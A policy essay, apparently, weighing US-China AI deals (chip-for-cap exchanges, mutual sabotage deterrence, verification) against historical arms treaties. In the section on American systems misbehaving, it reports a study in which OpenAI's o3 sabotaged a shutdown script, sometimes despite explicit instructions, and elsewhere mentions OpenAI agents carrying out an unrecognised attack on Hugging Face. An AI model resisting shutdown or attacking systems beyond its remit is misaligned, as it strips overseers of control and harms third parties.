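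How close the United States and China are in AI depends on the measure. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Global Times, found a performance gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States closely. The gap in compute is far larger. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China.

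Parrack uses this figure to argue that the United States can accept pacing. It could cap the compute that laboratories use for research while continuing to deploy AI, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research. If he is right, Washington would lose relatively little from pacing but a great deal from giving up chip controls to get it. ChinaTalk's article also concludes that the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead.

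These arguments weaken the case for offering China chips in exchange for a deal, but they are more about which country would stay ahead than whether both would be safe. Chinese laboratories would still be free to build dangerous systems, only later. Goldstein and Salib can also reply that Beijing has already rejected slower progress at the frontier combined with continued American dominance in chips.

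A narrower kind of parity might require smaller concessions. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating but that the United States can still pursue a general technological advantage. The two countries could therefore accept the same ceiling on their most dangerous systems while the United States kept more chips for everything else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also give both countries equal standing by making them founding members of the council that governs the agreement and having each verify compliance independently. Equal rules and status would answer part of Beijing's complaint without any transfer of chips, but they would not remove its fear that a country with nine times as much compute could break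 the rules and win.

### When each side can sabotage the other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a grimmer reason for rivals to settle. Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state has a strong motive to interfere first if its rival is about to build superintelligence, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system and puts everyone in danger if it loses control.

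A rival would also have the means to sabotage a frontier project, because such a project needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. The rival could start by spying and secretly damaging a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Since neither can safely bid for dominance, each has a reason to hold back and to show the other that it is doing so, even without trust.

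In the small model, a credible threat of sabotage can make the leader willing to deal even if it has little fear of catastrophe. Suppose the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning an undisturbed race, but a one-in-three chance that the follower will wreck its project and leave it with nothing. Its overall chance of winning is then about 53%, so it would accept an equal split even if it put the risk of catastrophe at only 5%.

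This argument is also a reason not to seek a decisive lead. The China Books Review essay predicts that the further behind China thinks it is, the greater its incentive for sabotage will be. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that adversaries may take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat, even if it isn't capable of overturning the balance of power. The paper suggests that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

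Critics first attacked the nuclear comparison. Mutual assured destruction relies on a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas Hendrycks's version requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised this kind of objection soon after the paper appeared. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that their case depends only on projects being vulnerable and rivals being frightened, not on the comparison. This is a reasonable defence of the logic, but it doesn't make a first strike any less dangerous.

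Critics also doubt that a state would know when to act, because AI improves gradually and the decisive advance might be a software change inside a building the state can't see into. The paper's suggested tripwire is the point at which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and its defenders add that a racer who doesn't know exactly where the tripwire is may be more careful. But Amodei says AI already helps build its successors, and does so increasingly, so each government could keep telling itself that the moment hadn't come.

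Another objection is that sabotage would only delay the victim, which would then rebuild in better-protected places or hit back. The defenders answer that large data centres are slow to replace and hard to hide, and that a state could begin with limited attacks as a warning. But a limited attack works as a warning only if the target recognises it as one. OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack. If similar agents had damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing could have mistaken the accident for the start of an American campaign. Because of this risk, mutual sabotage seems more convincing as a reason to sign an agreement than as a substitute for one.

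### What each side could take back

In a version of Goldstein and Salib's exchange, Washington would license chips for China, and each country would cap the size of its training runs and let the other verify the cap. Whether either government could risk going first would depend on what it could recover if the other cheated.

| What a side gives | Who gives it | What it can recover if the other cheats |
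|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | United States | Nothing already shipped, though it can stop later shipments |
| High-bandwidth memory | United States and its allies | Nothing already shipped, and it may already be inside Chinese chips |
| Rented computing time | United States | Almost everything, by cutting off access |
| A cap on its own training runs | Both | The freedom to train, overnight, but not the time it lost |
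| Access for inspectors | Both | Future visits, but not the secrets inspectors have already seen |

China could drop its cap the day after the last delivery and use the American chips to train a bigger model, so Washington would want to hold chips back until China had kept its promises for some time. Beijing would want them early, both as compensation and as protection against an American violation. With a ninth of America's compute, it could not keep up even if it dropped its own cap as soon as it caught Washington cheating. But the chips that gave China this protection would also make a Chinese violation more dangerous.

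Delivery by instalments would reduce the problem. Phillips-Robins recommends limiting the number of H200s and using each shipment as leverage, as the administration did in the Middle East, where it announced large sales and then released the chips slowly. By May 2026, according to Tech Trenches, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. Suppose Washington released them in ten quarterly shipments of 75,000, each after China passed an inspection. If China broke the cap after the third shipment, it would keep 225,000 chips and lose the other 525,000. After the ninth, it would have only 75,000 left to lose, so its temptation to cheat would grow towards the end.

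An open-ended supply would avoid this because no shipment would be the last. It would also suit a product that ages quickly, since Nvidia released the H200 in 2024 and has already surpassed it with a newer line. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* contrasts the Biden administration's fixed limit on chip performance with an approach based on relative advantage. A quota that rose with American computing capacity would follow the relative approach and could continue as long as both sides kept their caps.

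Washington has so far sold chip access for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026), but it got no concessions from Beijing. When Trump moved to allow H200 sales to China that December, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was getting little in return for chips that China didn't want.

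The second half of that complaint is a problem for any exchange. Chinese firms' demand for rented and smuggled American chips suggests they would gladly buy more, but Beijing would have to sign the deal, and it has avoided the H200. High-bandwidth memory would probably interest Beijing more, because China could use it in chips of its own design. The memory would also help China become independent of American suppliers, and Washington would then have much less to withhold.

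Rented compute has the opposite weakness. Washington can switch it off at once, so it is safe to offer, but the November rule has just reminded Beijing how little security it provides. A smaller first offer might be easier. China Books Review's essay suggests that Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos, with a cap on usage, to look for flaws in the software of an agreed list of important Chinese firms in exchange for Chinese restraint. Washington could end the arrangement at any time, and China would keep the repairs. But Beijing would have to let American engineers see the flaws first, and might well refuse.

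The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that any such arrangement would bind China, because it says Beijing has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements and used its power to stop others from enforcing the obligations. Delivering the chips in instalments would partly address this objection, since Washington could withhold a shipment without going to a court or a trade body. But China could respond by withholding rare earths, as it has before. The two governments could agree to exchange regular deliveries of chips and rare earths, both conditional on compliance with the caps. Each would then have something to withhold, although a government that planned to cheat could build up a stockpile first.

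## The case for keeping the lead and signing nothing binding

In every exchange in the previous section, Washington would give up chips or freedom of action in return for promises it may not be able to check. Supporters of a unilateral lead want the United States to stay ahead by its own means, without accepting limits agreed with China, and they don't think such promises are worth the concessions. They would talk to Beijing about safety practice and emergencies, and otherwise compete. They can also point out that no binding deal is on offer, since Beijing has not publicly proposed to slow down.

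### Talking without signing

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, made this case a week before the Beijing summit in *AI Dialogue with China*. Treaties could limit battleships by tonnage, but AI has no equivalent unit. A model's parameter count (the number of values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to its abilities, and research that complies with a treaty looks the same as research that breaks it. The limits therefore hold back the honest party, while the other can cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention, or walk out, as Japan did from the Washington Naval Treaty. Even a legal exit can hurt those who stayed, because they have organised their work around limits that their rival has dropped.

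R Street welcomes dialogue but fears it will drift into commitments. It especially dislikes the Treasury's leading role, because finance officials may want binding frameworks and metrics to present as summit results.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, also oppose a treaty, but unlike R Street, they don't put protecting the lead first. They would limit the dialogue to exchanging technical practice because they think the two governments lack the minimum trust needed to negotiate. They consider even Paul Triolo's idea of agreed red lines on cyber operations and model theft too ambitious for the next phase, though red lines might come later. They also reject trading better chips for limits on Chinese open-source models.

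They cite the Lima principle of 2024 as an example of what such talks can produce. On their reading, Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons. This method suits precautions that a government would take anyway, such as testing whether its models could help someone make bioweapons. It can't produce precautions that each side would take only if the other did too. The clearest example is slowing frontier development.

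### Trump's speech in Shenzhen

Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly before his talks with Xi, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He was rejecting much more than a treaty. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management.

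Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the key word as "robust" instead of "globalist", and no official transcript is known. "Globalist" would mainly rule out international bodies, while "robust" would also rule out strong American laws. "Globalist" seems more likely, because Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* also uses it and Trump had told the United Nations in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. With either word, "anything to control or stifle SI" would include a two-country limit on development, so the "joint guardrails" he mentioned the next day would presumably have to be much lighter.

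In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails but would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he added (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). In September he had also argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026).

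Trump's claim in the interview that China has no guardrails is hard to defend. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that when the interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump answered that whatever Xi says is law there. If so, Xi could impose a limit on Chinese companies more easily than Trump could on American ones, and Washington has more reason to doubt his willingness to do so than his ability.

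### Can anyone verify a deal?

Opponents of a deal often combine three claims: that nobody could verify it, that China would cheat, and that limits would do more harm than good. Each could be true without the others.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the broadest version of the first claim. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They conclude that computing time, model weights (the files that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity can't be inspected or capped. According to a footnote, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of the article from a conversation with one of the authors, so it carries less weight as expert testimony than it seems to.

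The phishing example shows that inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on particular uses, but not that they would be unable to enforce a cap on large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes verifying such a cap by tracking chips. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips already "in the wild", which also requires knowing where the chips are. They could object that smugglers regularly defeat export controls, but that would weaken the case for their own policy as much as the case for a treaty.

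The best way to refute this claim would be a realistic trial. One team would try to hide forbidden training runs, and inspectors would try to find them from records of chip use. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes sending similar records to a joint secretariat. If the inspectors caught nearly every attempt in time, without learning commercial or military secrets, at least one kind of limit would be verifiable, though R Street would still be right that ordinary research is hard to police.

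### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, Beijing knows that American courts will make American companies obey, while the Communist Party will make sure that Chinese companies don't. Slowing everyone else down while it speeds up would help China catch up.

If Beijing wanted limits in order to break them, it should have welcomed Amodei's call for pacing, but Chinese state media attacked it in the autumn of 2026. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that Amodei's version came with tighter chip controls, which would keep China from gaining by breaking the limits. Beijing's reaction to an offer of mutual limits without those controls would therefore help test their argument.

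The claim is hard to refute completely. If China kept an agreement under close inspection, that might show only that the inspections worked. More convincing evidence would be a case where China could have gained by secretly breaking a burdensome promise, but later disclosures showed that it had kept its word. Such cases rarely come to light quickly. But a deal doesn't require China to be honest if inspectors can catch violations before they matter, so this claim is decisive only together with the first.

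### What limits would cost the leader

A binding deal would put the United States at a greater disadvantage because it has more to lose. A slowdown could erase its lead, inspectors might learn how its best systems work, and its armed forces might have to do without tools they want. If Washington also supplied chips as part of the deal, it would strengthen the rival it was trying to protect itself against. CBS News quoted Trump making the commercial version of this argument after September's summit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

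There is very little evidence about the size of these costs. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November, after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January and investors worried that tighter rules would slow the industry. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value. But share prices reflect expected profits, and the American rules that investors feared wouldn't bind Chinese competitors. A mutual limit might cost American companies less.

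The United States would also lose less of its lead in a slowdown if the slowdown held China back too, as The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) argues. Dodge and Hochberg give this some unintended support by saying that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If a temporary slowdown at American laboratories left the capability gap roughly unchanged, the United States would seem to give up much less by accepting limits. Evidence that racing is more dangerous than Washington believes would also refute the case for keeping the lead, because it would mean that limits prevent more harm.

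The small bargaining model shows how the three claims combine. Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 80% and Beijing accepts that its own is 20%. Suppose also that an undetected violation would leave Washington with nothing, while one that inspectors catch in time would do no harm. The table uses the best terms for Washington that Beijing would accept.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Racing is worth, to Washington | Best deal is worth | Highest chance of an undetected violation that Washington could accept | Share of violations inspectors must catch if China is certain to cheat |
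|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.81 | 9% | 91% |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.86 | 37% | 63% |

Someone who sees little danger in the race will therefore reject a deal unless inspections are nearly perfect or China is fairly trustworthy, but a person who sees a 30% risk could accept much weaker inspections, even if they expect China to cheat. So much of the argument about verification is about how dangerous the race is.

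### If the lead shrinks

In September Trump said the United States led China by a year to a year and a half, and that some people put the lead at two years. McGuire estimated that month that it was six months to a year. Such a lead is hard to keep. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs could last five to ten years, but they think it will end much sooner unless enforcement improves. They describe men in Singapore whom prosecutors accused of lying about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. American authorities are also investigating whether a woman close to Nvidia's former chief executive worked for Chinese intelligence and helped smuggle chips. Beijing calls the spying accusations a smear.

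Supporters of keeping the lead without a binding deal would answer that the November rule on overseas data centres closes one of these gaps, and that leaks are a reason for better enforcement. If enforcement fails, waiting will have weakened Washington's bargaining position. In the model, at a 5% risk of catastrophe, a fall in Washington's chance of winning from 80% to 60% would lower the least it should accept from 0.74 to 0.55. A country that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to negotiate early, although China might still demand better terms once it had caught up.

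### If America's own systems misbehave

A lead protects the United States from Chinese AI only if American AI does what its operators want. Pete Hegseth accepts some risk that it won't. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, which disputes that America is in a race it must win at all costs, quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

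Dodge and Hochberg take the danger seriously. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, which tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They write that such systems are developing "a mind of their own", yet they recommend going as fast as possible, partly because "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". That may be true when the threat is a hostile Chinese system, but it is much less reassuring when the threat is a faulty American one, since its successor could have the same fault.

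Trump's answer to the risk from AI is law enforcement. Lautier reports that when Douthat mentioned industry leaders who see a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people claim and that the Justice Department could manage it. He said he had told the head of one large AI company to prepare to go to jail. The threat might make executives more careful, but it can't prevent an accident they don't foresee.

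Washington can also hold back a model without asking China. On 12 June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. This is the best answer supporters of the unilateral lead have, because it shows that safety doesn't always need a treaty. But repeatedly holding back American models would eventually reduce the lead, and a president who fears "a deep second position" will be reluctant to do it while China carries on.

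### Whether informal contact can handle accidents

R Street points to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model for handling accidents that cross borders, because it helped in crises without limiting any weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander would add urgent contact between scheduled meetings. Bessent officially announced similar plans on 10 November, promising an exchange of methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for serious incidents. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working.

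A working channel could stop Beijing from mistaking a runaway American agent for an attack, which may be the most urgent of these dangers. But the channel would help only if the Americans knew what had happened. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so if the victim had been Chinese, Washington would at first have had nothing useful to tell Beijing. Supporters of informal contact can fairly reply that a treaty limiting training runs wouldn't have identified the agents any faster.

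Informal contact also lets a government stay silent when an accident would embarrass it or reveal what its best systems can do. The two governments could address this by promising to report serious incidents within a set time. Such a promise would not slow any American laboratory, so even someone who rejects every limit on development could support it. R Street, which warns of a drift into commitments, might still see it as the first step.

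## What past arms agreements show about strength, parity and fear

People on every side of the AI debate cite old arms agreements. McGuire points to the treaties that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, while R Street points to one that Japan abandoned and another that the Soviet Union broke. Six cases between 1922 and 1987 allow a rough test of the competing claims. If overwhelming strength were enough to bring a deal, the American nuclear monopoly should have produced one in 1946. The claim that deals require a shared fear of catastrophe would be wrong if rivals signed one without that fear.

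### The naval race of the 1920s

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during it, and Britain had to try to match them. The race strained all three budgets, and voters wanted disarmament, especially in America, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. At a conference in Washington in 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries build no battleships for ten years and scrap those under construction. He also wanted to fix their total tonnage at a ratio of 10 for the United States, 10 for Britain and 6 for Japan.

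Measured by fleet strength, Britain gave up the most. The Japanese delegates put the existing strengths of the British, American and Japanese fleets at 147, 100 and 70.5. Britain therefore accepted equality with an American fleet about two-thirds the size of its own, because it expected to come third if the naval race continued. McGuire knows of no arms control agreement between unequal states that made the leader give up its overall advantage, but Britain's decision comes close to being an exception. Britain did keep the freedom to build cruisers, which it needed to guard its empire's sea routes.

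Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy's estimate was similar, so the Americans insisted on 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, overruled his protesting officers and accepted the 60% ratio. He saw that mutual limits would also shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains.

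In return, Katō obtained a ban on new fortifications on many of the three powers' Pacific islands. Hughes agreed because he thought Congress would never pay for big bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. Without such bases the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan, so The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that Japan ended up dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

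American strength helped greatly in reaching this agreement, though it lay mostly in ships the United States had not yet built. Britain and Japan both accepted that they would do badly in a longer race, so mutual optimism did not prevent a deal. The expense was reason enough to stop, even without fear of the end of civilisation. But the United States, the strongest shipbuilder, also wanted to stop, and it made concessions to Japan in return for Japan accepting a lower ratio.

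The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Competition then moved to cruisers, so the powers negotiated again in 1927 and 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. R Street counts the treaty as a failure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that several parties had already broken it, some only in spirit. Even so, the treaty restrained battleship building for more than a decade, and Japan had to give two years' warning before leaving.

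### The American atomic monopoly

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put them under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer changed. A State Department committee first proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and every nuclear plant with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

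Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it harsher. He removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and called for swift punishment of violators. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would have given up almost nothing, so Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the deal. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the United States was asking Moscow to reveal its only two cards, the state of its atomic research and the size of its uranium and thorium reserves.

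The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with the opposite order, asking the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while Washington could use its monopoly to coerce other countries. In December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow's veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

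Stalin's cables suggest he cared more about appearances than a deal. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked permission to propose permanent international inspection because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving it out, and Stalin agreed. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

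The American nuclear monopoly failed to bring a deal partly because each side thought time favoured it. Stalin expected to catch up, or to offset the bomb with his large army. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the uranium to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. This was a nearly pure case of mutual optimism, and it arose even though only one side had the weapon.

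The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs as late as 1947, and Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with Moscow. McGuire could fairly reply that his condition was never met, because Stalin did not believe he had lost. But if a monopoly on a weapon that had just destroyed two cities didn't convince Stalin that he had lost, a lead of 18 or 24 months in AI may not convince Beijing.

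Zaidi and Dafoe think that parity in both nuclear and conventional forces would also have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. But they list it as one of several changes that might have rescued the talks, including leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. Scientists and much of the public were already afraid in 1946, but Stalin seemed not to be, and most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead.

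Inspection was also a problem. Moscow would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington as a mortal threat. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman later based a theory of why arms control is rare on this trade-off. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, so it would be wrong to blame the balance of power alone.

### Before and after the Cuban Missile Crisis

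In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or more, as Finke notes. The following June, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

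McGuire uses the Cuban missile crisis as his main example of how a shock can lead to arms agreements. He writes that American-Soviet nuclear negotiations "produced zero substantive results" before the crisis, and that the 1963 agreements were the first to set up crisis communications and limit certain dangerous activities.

He is right about crisis communications but overstates the rest. From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while negotiating a test ban in Geneva. In December 1959, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which forbids military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets the original signatories inspect one another's stations at any time. The superpowers had therefore agreed to a nuclear limit, with inspections, almost three years before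 the crisis.

McGuire could answer that these results required little sacrifice or were fragile. Neither superpower needed nuclear weapons in Antarctica. The pause in testing rested on separate promises instead of a treaty, and the Soviet Union ended it with a series of very large nuclear tests. He could also point out that Moscow had refused a similar partial test ban when Washington and London offered it in August 1962. The crisis is the obvious explanation for what changed over the next 12 months, but not the only one. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had been growing since the 1950s, and Moscow's worsening quarrel with China gave it a reason to improve relations with the West.

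Fear probably helped to finish a negotiation that was already well advanced. By 1963 the two sides had spent almost five years arguing about test bans, so they had drafts and knew which kinds of test they could detect from abroad. The United States and China would be much less prepared to reach an agreement after a similar shock in AI, because they have not begun to negotiate limits.

The agreements were also modest for a crisis of that size. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. A ban on underground tests seemed to require them, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground testing legal and went on developing new warheads. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, but the treaty did not stop Moscow from catching up. The first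 negotiated limits on the superpowers' main nuclear forces came nine years later.

### Near parity in 1972

By May 1972 the Soviet buildup had turned American superiority into parity, according to an official Department of Defense history. That month President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, together known as SALT I. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles.

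Parity probably made these agreements easier to sign, since neither side had to accept being weaker. But the American records collected in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) show that both governments also had doubts about what they were giving up. In 1969 Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, planned 12 missile defence sites, which they hoped to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. The Senate split evenly on the project, which survived only because the vice president broke the tie.

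In April 1970 the United States offered to let each side defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money for more defensive sites. The Soviets liked the idea, and American officials then worried that Congress would find out. Kissinger still asked for sites to protect missile fields, although he privately admitted having "no military rationale" for them.

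The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, reports that Moscow had concluded that a race in missile defences was not in its interest. The CIA noted in August 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back the system around Moscow, probably because they realised a determined attack could overwhelm it. The Vietnam War also put Nixon under political pressure to reach some kind of settlement, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*, published by the University of Virginia Press.

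Supporters of negotiating from strength can fairly say that the American programme gave Moscow something to bargain over. It was useful in the talks because Washington was willing to give most of it up.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance using satellites and other tools that did not require access to the other side's territory. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* calls these "national technical means". The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But SALT I did not restrict missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The United States was ahead in these, and Kissinger had argued in 1969 that banning them would weaken its ability to retaliate. Both countries later added thousands of warheads to their missiles.

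SALT's lessons may not carry over to AI for another reason. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further gains stop mattering much. A few hundred more missiles would have changed little in 1972, but two countries with equally good AI might still expect a great deal from the next advance.

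The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, needed little bargaining because Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. It had no inspection system. R Street says the Soviet Union began developing such weapons in secret, on a massive scale, immediately after signing. As president of Russia, Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation. The violation bears out R Street's warning about secret cheating and shows that a signature by itself is poor evidence that a deal worked. But American restraint began before the treaty, so the United States might have been just as exposed without it.

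### The missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best historical evidence that pressure can help produce an arms agreement. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe and to offer Moscow talks about them (National Security Archive, 2009). The first Pershing II missiles arrived in late 1983 and could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

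The timing fits this explanation poorly. When the missiles arrived, the Soviets walked out of the talks, and their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later wrote that Ronald Reagan's belligerence had backfired. Negotiations recovered only after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that he wanted to end the arms race because he thought it was dangerous and was devastating the Soviet economy.

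Some of Gorbachev's generals had reached a similar view of nuclear war years earlier. Soviet plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, had officers draft a plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which Gorbachev announced in January 1986. Reagan also wanted abolition, although few of his officials did. Both leaders' fear of nuclear war was stronger than their governments' enthusiasm for disarmament.

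At first Moscow would accept an INF treaty only as part of a package with limits on strategic weapons and American missile defences in space. The Politburo dropped that condition on 26 February 1987. Its minutes, in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, record that Gromyko suggested taking the Soviet SS-20 missiles out of the package even though he thought it would be "a step backwards". Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued that a quick INF treaty was the only way to get a larger one before Reagan left office, which suggests that the Soviet government still hoped for a larger deal and was not simply surrendering.

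Gorbachev also gave up the Oka, a new short-range missile that his armed forces prized. He kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting where he made the concession. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime", and Gorbachev replaced him after an amateur pilot from West Germany got past Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. The concession was smaller than the Americans knew. The treaty covered missiles with a range of at least 500 kilometres, and Soviet tests of the Oka had covered only 400, but an internal document put its real range at up to 600. The document's drafters advised against telling Washington.

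The pressure of American missiles gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, but under Gorbachev's predecessors the same missiles had led the Soviets to walk out of talks. Gorbachev's supporters in the military accepted the treaty's unequal numbers because it removed that pressure by scrapping the American weapons they feared most. Under McGuire's plan for AI, an agreement would not remove the American pressure.

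Moscow surprised Washington by offering inspections at any time and place, which was more than the Americans were willing to accept on their own soil. *Milestones*, a State Department history, describes the INF Treaty as the first that required the two countries to destroy existing weapons. The treaty expired on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew (National Security Archive, 2019). Washington had accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kind.

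### China's own record

China denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a way for the existing nuclear powers to protect their monopoly. It tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

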